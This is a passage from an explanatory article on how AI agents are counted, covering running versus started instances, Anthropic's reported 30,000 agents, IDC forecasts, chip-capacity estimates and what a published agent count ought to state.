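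The test depends on restoring the original conditions. If the model has changed since Wednesday, or the file that R read no longer exists, the reruns may succeed for reasons unrelated to P's instruction. The test may also point to more than one cause. Clearer wording from P might have prevented the error, but so might a rule that stopped the layout agent from changing numbers, and the company was responsible for both.

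## How many AI agents are there, and what is being counted?

Published figures run from 30 AI agents to more than a billion, mostly because they count different things. Even within one company, the count depends on the unit counted. Suppose 500 programmers at Ines's company each give the coding assistant one job a day, and each job starts six instances.

| Unit | What counts as one | Ines's job | 500 similar jobs in a day |
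|---|---|---|---|
| Agent product | A vendor's product, however many customers use it | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment | One configured agent in service | 1 | 1 |
| Registered identity | One entry in an identity register | 1, if the register names deployments | 1 |
| Instances running at one moment | Each copy that is running at that moment | 0 to 4 | About 125 on average in working hours |
| Instances started over a period | Each copy that starts during the period | 6 or 7 | 3,000 |
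| Tasks completed | Each finished piece of work | 1, or 4 with the sub-agents' tasks | 500, or 2,000 |

The company could truthfully say it has 1, 125 or 3,000 coding agents, or 500 if it counts sessions. SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, describes how one session can launch a burst of short-lived sub-agents, so the number of instances can rise while the number of sessions stays the same.

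### Running at once and started in a day

The number of agents running at one moment is a stock, and the number that start over a period is a flow. A simple formula, which engineers call Little's law, connects them:

average number running = instances started per minute × average lifetime in minutes

A platform that starts 100,000 instances a day starts about 69 a minute. About 139 are running at once if each lasts two minutes, and about 33,000 if each lasts eight hours. Multiplying the start rate by the average duration gives the average number running at once over any period in which that number doesn't steadily grow or shrink, even if agents start at irregular times.

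The 125 in the table is the average number running at once during an eight-hour working day, assuming that all 3,000 instances start in those hours and last 20 minutes on average. Over the full 24 hours, the average would be 42, so anyone who publishes an average has to state which hours it covers. A company that buys computing capacity also needs to know the peak, which could be much higher than either average if everyone starts a job at nine o'clock.

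A few long-lived agents can make up most of a count taken at one moment. If 99,000 of the 100,000 instances last two minutes and the other 1,000 run all day, an average of about 1,140 are running at once. The long-lived agents account for 1,000 of those, or 88%, but only 1% of the starts. A security tool that lists running agents once an hour has a one-in-30 chance of recording any particular two-minute agent.

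The calculation also depends on whether the company counts pauses as part of an agent's lifetime. A1 was paused and stored in a file for 15 hours, from six in the evening until nine the next morning. If every programmer leaves one agent waiting for approval overnight, the company has 500 agents at midnight when it includes paused agents and none when it counts only running processes.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

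Anthropic gave the clearest recent count from an AI company in September 2026, when it said that its main in-house platform had been running about 30,000 agents at any given moment in August, for research and engineering (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* calls this the company's "most-used" internal platform, so the count leaves out agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms and all the agents its customers run. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives "over 30,000" for the company without mentioning that the count covers only one platform, so someone who read only that report could take the figure for a company-wide total.

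A count of 30,000 agents running at once doesn't show how many agents Anthropic started. Keeping that many running would take 21.6 million starts a day if each agent ran for two minutes, or 90,000 if each ran for eight hours.

A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and Anthropic said in the same statement that it analyzed more than a billion decisions in August. Spread over 30,000 agents running all month, that is about one decision every 80 seconds for each agent. At that rate, an agent that ran for two minutes would make only one or two decisions, which is very few for research or engineering, so most of the agents running at any moment probably lasted much longer. Many may also have been waiting for programs to finish or for people to reply, unless one "decision" covers several steps.

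Anthropic controls the platform and checks every action, so it is well placed to count agents accurately by its own definition. None of the three news reports gives that definition, and the total could depend heavily on it. If every main agent had three sub-agents working at the same time, 30,000 agents would be working on only 7,500 separate jobs.

### Products, platforms, registers and surveys

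The figure of 30 is the number of products that Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents the design and safety features of prominent agent products in six categories. According to the index's website, this edition covers fewer systems than the 2024 edition because the team changed its criteria and studied each system in greater depth, so the smaller number isn't evidence that there are fewer agents. A list like this is useful for comparing products, but it counts a coding assistant once even if it has a million users.

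Agent platforms publish counts based on their own records, often as growth rates without totals. Salesforce reports that the average number of agents each organization activated on its platform nearly tripled over a fiscal year, but the total can't be calculated from that average without the number of organizations. Salesforce also counts the tasks that agents complete, which it calls "Agentic Work Units". In April 2026, the number of completed tasks was growing by 15% a month, which would multiply it more than fivefold in a year. Completed tasks seem to be growing faster than the number of agents, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because new customers add to the total number of tasks without necessarily raising the average number of agents per customer.

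Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) measures usage by counting active customers, so a bank that runs 10,000 agents counts the same as a shop that runs one. This avoids double counting sub-agents and forks, but it can't show whether existing customers are running more agents than before.

The number of agents in an identity register depends on what people register and delete. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, most organizations don't treat agents as separate identity holders, so registers probably miss most agents. Registers can also overcount, because they may contain retired agents, a separate entry for each customer of one vendor, or fake identities that are easy to create.

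Surveys can include agents that no provider sees, such as those using an open model on a company's own machines, but they usually count people or organizations. The market-research company IDC (2025) reported that 40% of US enterprises and 27% of Chinese enterprises already had agents in production. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults by the research organization Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work that they used to hand to a coworker or contractor (Epoch AI, *Economic impact of AI*). Neither result gives the number of agents, and a manager who answers for a whole company may not know about the agent on Ines's laptop.

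Researchers can also measure traffic. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from applications to AI models, classifies each customer key (the code that identifies a customer's application) as agentic, human or mixed. It uses seven signals, such as how often the application calls tools and how long it waits between requests. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that in August 2026 agents used 7.3 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) and humans used 1.4 trillion, on a seven-day average.

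This doesn't mean there were five times as many agents as people. One key can serve thousands of agents, and agents repeatedly send the same text to the model as they work. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which the model had processed before. Without those, the agents' total falls below 1.1 trillion, less than the human total, although some of the human tokens may have been cached too. The mixed keys could also shift the balance either way. OpenRouter's data also omits anyone who buys directly from a model company or runs a model privately.

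### Forecasts of a billion agents

Articles for managers often repeat a forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028. Lantern Studios' *What 1.3 billion AI Agents by 2028 Means for Business Leaders* (2025), for example, credits the number to IDC. In December 2025, IDC published a lower forecast, based on the first results of a new model. It projected that "actively deployed" agents would exceed 1 billion in 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025.

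That implies about 25 million agents in 2025. If the number grew by the same percentage every year, it would reach about 400 million in 2028, less than a third of the older forecast of 1.3 billion. Growth may not be that even, but the forecaster has published a newer estimate since the 1.3 billion forecast.

IDC includes agents built into other applications, which could account for much of the billion. Suppose a word processor with 10 million users has an agent that corrects tables. That could count as one agent, because there is one product, or as 10 million, because every user has access to it. Counting by user makes a billion easy to reach, even if most users never open the feature.

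IDC's other projections suggest that its average agent would do very little. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026), a set of IDC slides, projects 217 billion actions and 3.7 trillion tokens a day for the billion agents, or 217 actions and 3,700 tokens a day per agent. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026), a blog post, assumes that a leading agent writes 100 tokens a second. At that speed, 3,700 tokens take 37 seconds. If each of the billion agents wrote for 37 seconds a day, about 430,000 would be writing at any moment, on average.

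The token projection looks too low, though. It works out to 17 tokens per action, about one short sentence. If OpenRouter's average is a daily one, as seven-day averages usually are, agents on that service alone were already using twice as many tokens in August 2026 as IDC projects for the whole world in 2029. IDC may count only some kinds of tokens or agents. Without cached tokens, OpenRouter's agents would be at about 30% of the projection, which is still a lot for one service three years earlier.

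### How many agents the chips could run

Agents need computer chips, so the supply of chips limits how many can run at once. Li and Bye (2026) estimated that limit for Epoch AI in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips use is holding back production, so they used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. Using tests of how many agents such hardware can serve, they estimated that these chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open models.

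This is the most agents the chips could run, and the actual number could be far lower. Data centers may open late, companies also use chips for training, and there may not be enough useful work for agents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they kept that share and used all of it for agents, they could run between 7 and 51 million. Agents on ordinary laptops would add to the total, but the overall estimate leaves them out because laptops use a different kind of memory.

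Any such limit soon goes out of date. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 could handle 4.6 times as much agent work as those sold by the same quarter of 2025. Their combined peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of computing power, grew only 2.6 times. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that Epoch AI's index of this capacity assumes each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier context, which the chip must keep in memory, plus about 1,000 new tokens. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 chip handled about half the predicted amount.

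A sub-agent usually starts with a fresh, short context, so the same memory can hold many more sub-agents like the log searcher than main agents that have been working all afternoon. An estimate of how many agents fit in memory therefore depends on the assumed mix of long and short jobs.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, directly measures how many agents different hardware can serve at an acceptable speed by replaying recorded coding jobs on it. It reports the result as agents per megawatt. Multiplying that figure by a data center's total power would overstate the number of agents, because the *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* measures only the power used by the chips and their memory, and a data center also needs power for cooling and other equipment.

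Some estimates convert computing power into human workers, which adds another assumption. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 7 million by comparing how much text models can produce with how much a person produces. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's gave about 100,000. 01.me estimated that there were 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026, each working 40 hours a week. If they took turns on the chips around the clock, only about 1.6 million would be running at once. The 01.me estimate treats rereading old text as using almost no resources, although the text takes up scarce memory.

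The number also depends on whether the count adjusts for speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that at the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about 1 million copies of a future AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. That would be equivalent to 50 million workers at human speed. Older estimates often count copies without giving a speed. For example, *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, quotes researcher Tom Davidson's projection of 3 million copies of GPT-5 running in parallel.

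| Figure | Unit | Date | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Prominent agent products | 2025 edition | Staufer and colleagues | Researchers' selection |
| About 30,000 | Agents running at once on one internal platform | August 2026 | Anthropic, reported by Soni | Company's own records |
| 6.8 million | "AI workers" at 40 hours a week | Early 2026 | 01.me | Computing capacity |
| About 25 million | Deployed agents | 2025 | Calculated from IDC | Market model |
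| 33–171 million | Agents that chips could run at once on the best models | Memory shipped through 2027 | Epoch AI | Computing capacity |
| 1.3 billion | Deployed agents | 2028 | IDC, quoted by Lantern Studios | Forecast |
| Over 1 billion | Actively deployed agents | 2029 | IDC | Market model |

Figures from different rows usually can't be compared directly. Anthropic's 30,000, for example, can't be read as 0.1% of IDC's 25 million, because Anthropic counted running agents and IDC counted deployed agents, which may be idle.

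### Choosing a count

A security team needs a list of agents more than a total. It should cover every agent the team might have to stop separately, including sub-agents, forks and paused agents. The platform should record every agent start as it happens, because periodic scans miss most short-lived agents.

An economist who wants to know how much work agents do should count completed tasks and agent-hours, the total time that agents spend running. In Ines's job, A1 and A2 both used computing time, but only A1's fix was useful. Counting instances would treat A2, the failed fork, as extra output. Agent-hours would include A2's running time as an input, while a count of completed tasks would leave A2 out.

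Anthropic published a well-labeled example of an agent count in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel on a research problem for more than 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the performance gap they had been asked to close, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The number of agents would be of little use alone, but with the hours and the cost, a reader can work out that an agent-hour cost about $22 and that the agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as the two people, if the people worked ordinary weeks.

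The number of agents is usually the wrong unit for limiting activity. A rule that allows 100 agents to run at once limits the load at any moment, but it still permits 72,000 two-minute agents a day. An operator could also get around it by combining four agents into one that does the same work. Limits on actions, spending or computing time are harder to avoid because they stay the same however the platform divides the job.

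To be comparable with other figures, a published count should state:

- what counts as one agent, and whether that includes sub-agents, forks, resumed agents and idle ones
- whether the figure is for one moment or a period, and whether it is an average or a peak
- which companies, platforms and places it covers
- whether somebody counted the agents, surveyed their users or estimated the number from something else
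- for agents running at once, their average lifetime, so that readers can work out how many started

Ines's company could report that, on one working day, a single deployment completed 500 jobs and started 3,000 instances, including sub-agents and forks, on the company's own platform. It could add that the instances ran for an average of 20 minutes, excluding pauses, and that the figures come from the platform's start and stop records, which don't cover assistants on employees' laptops.
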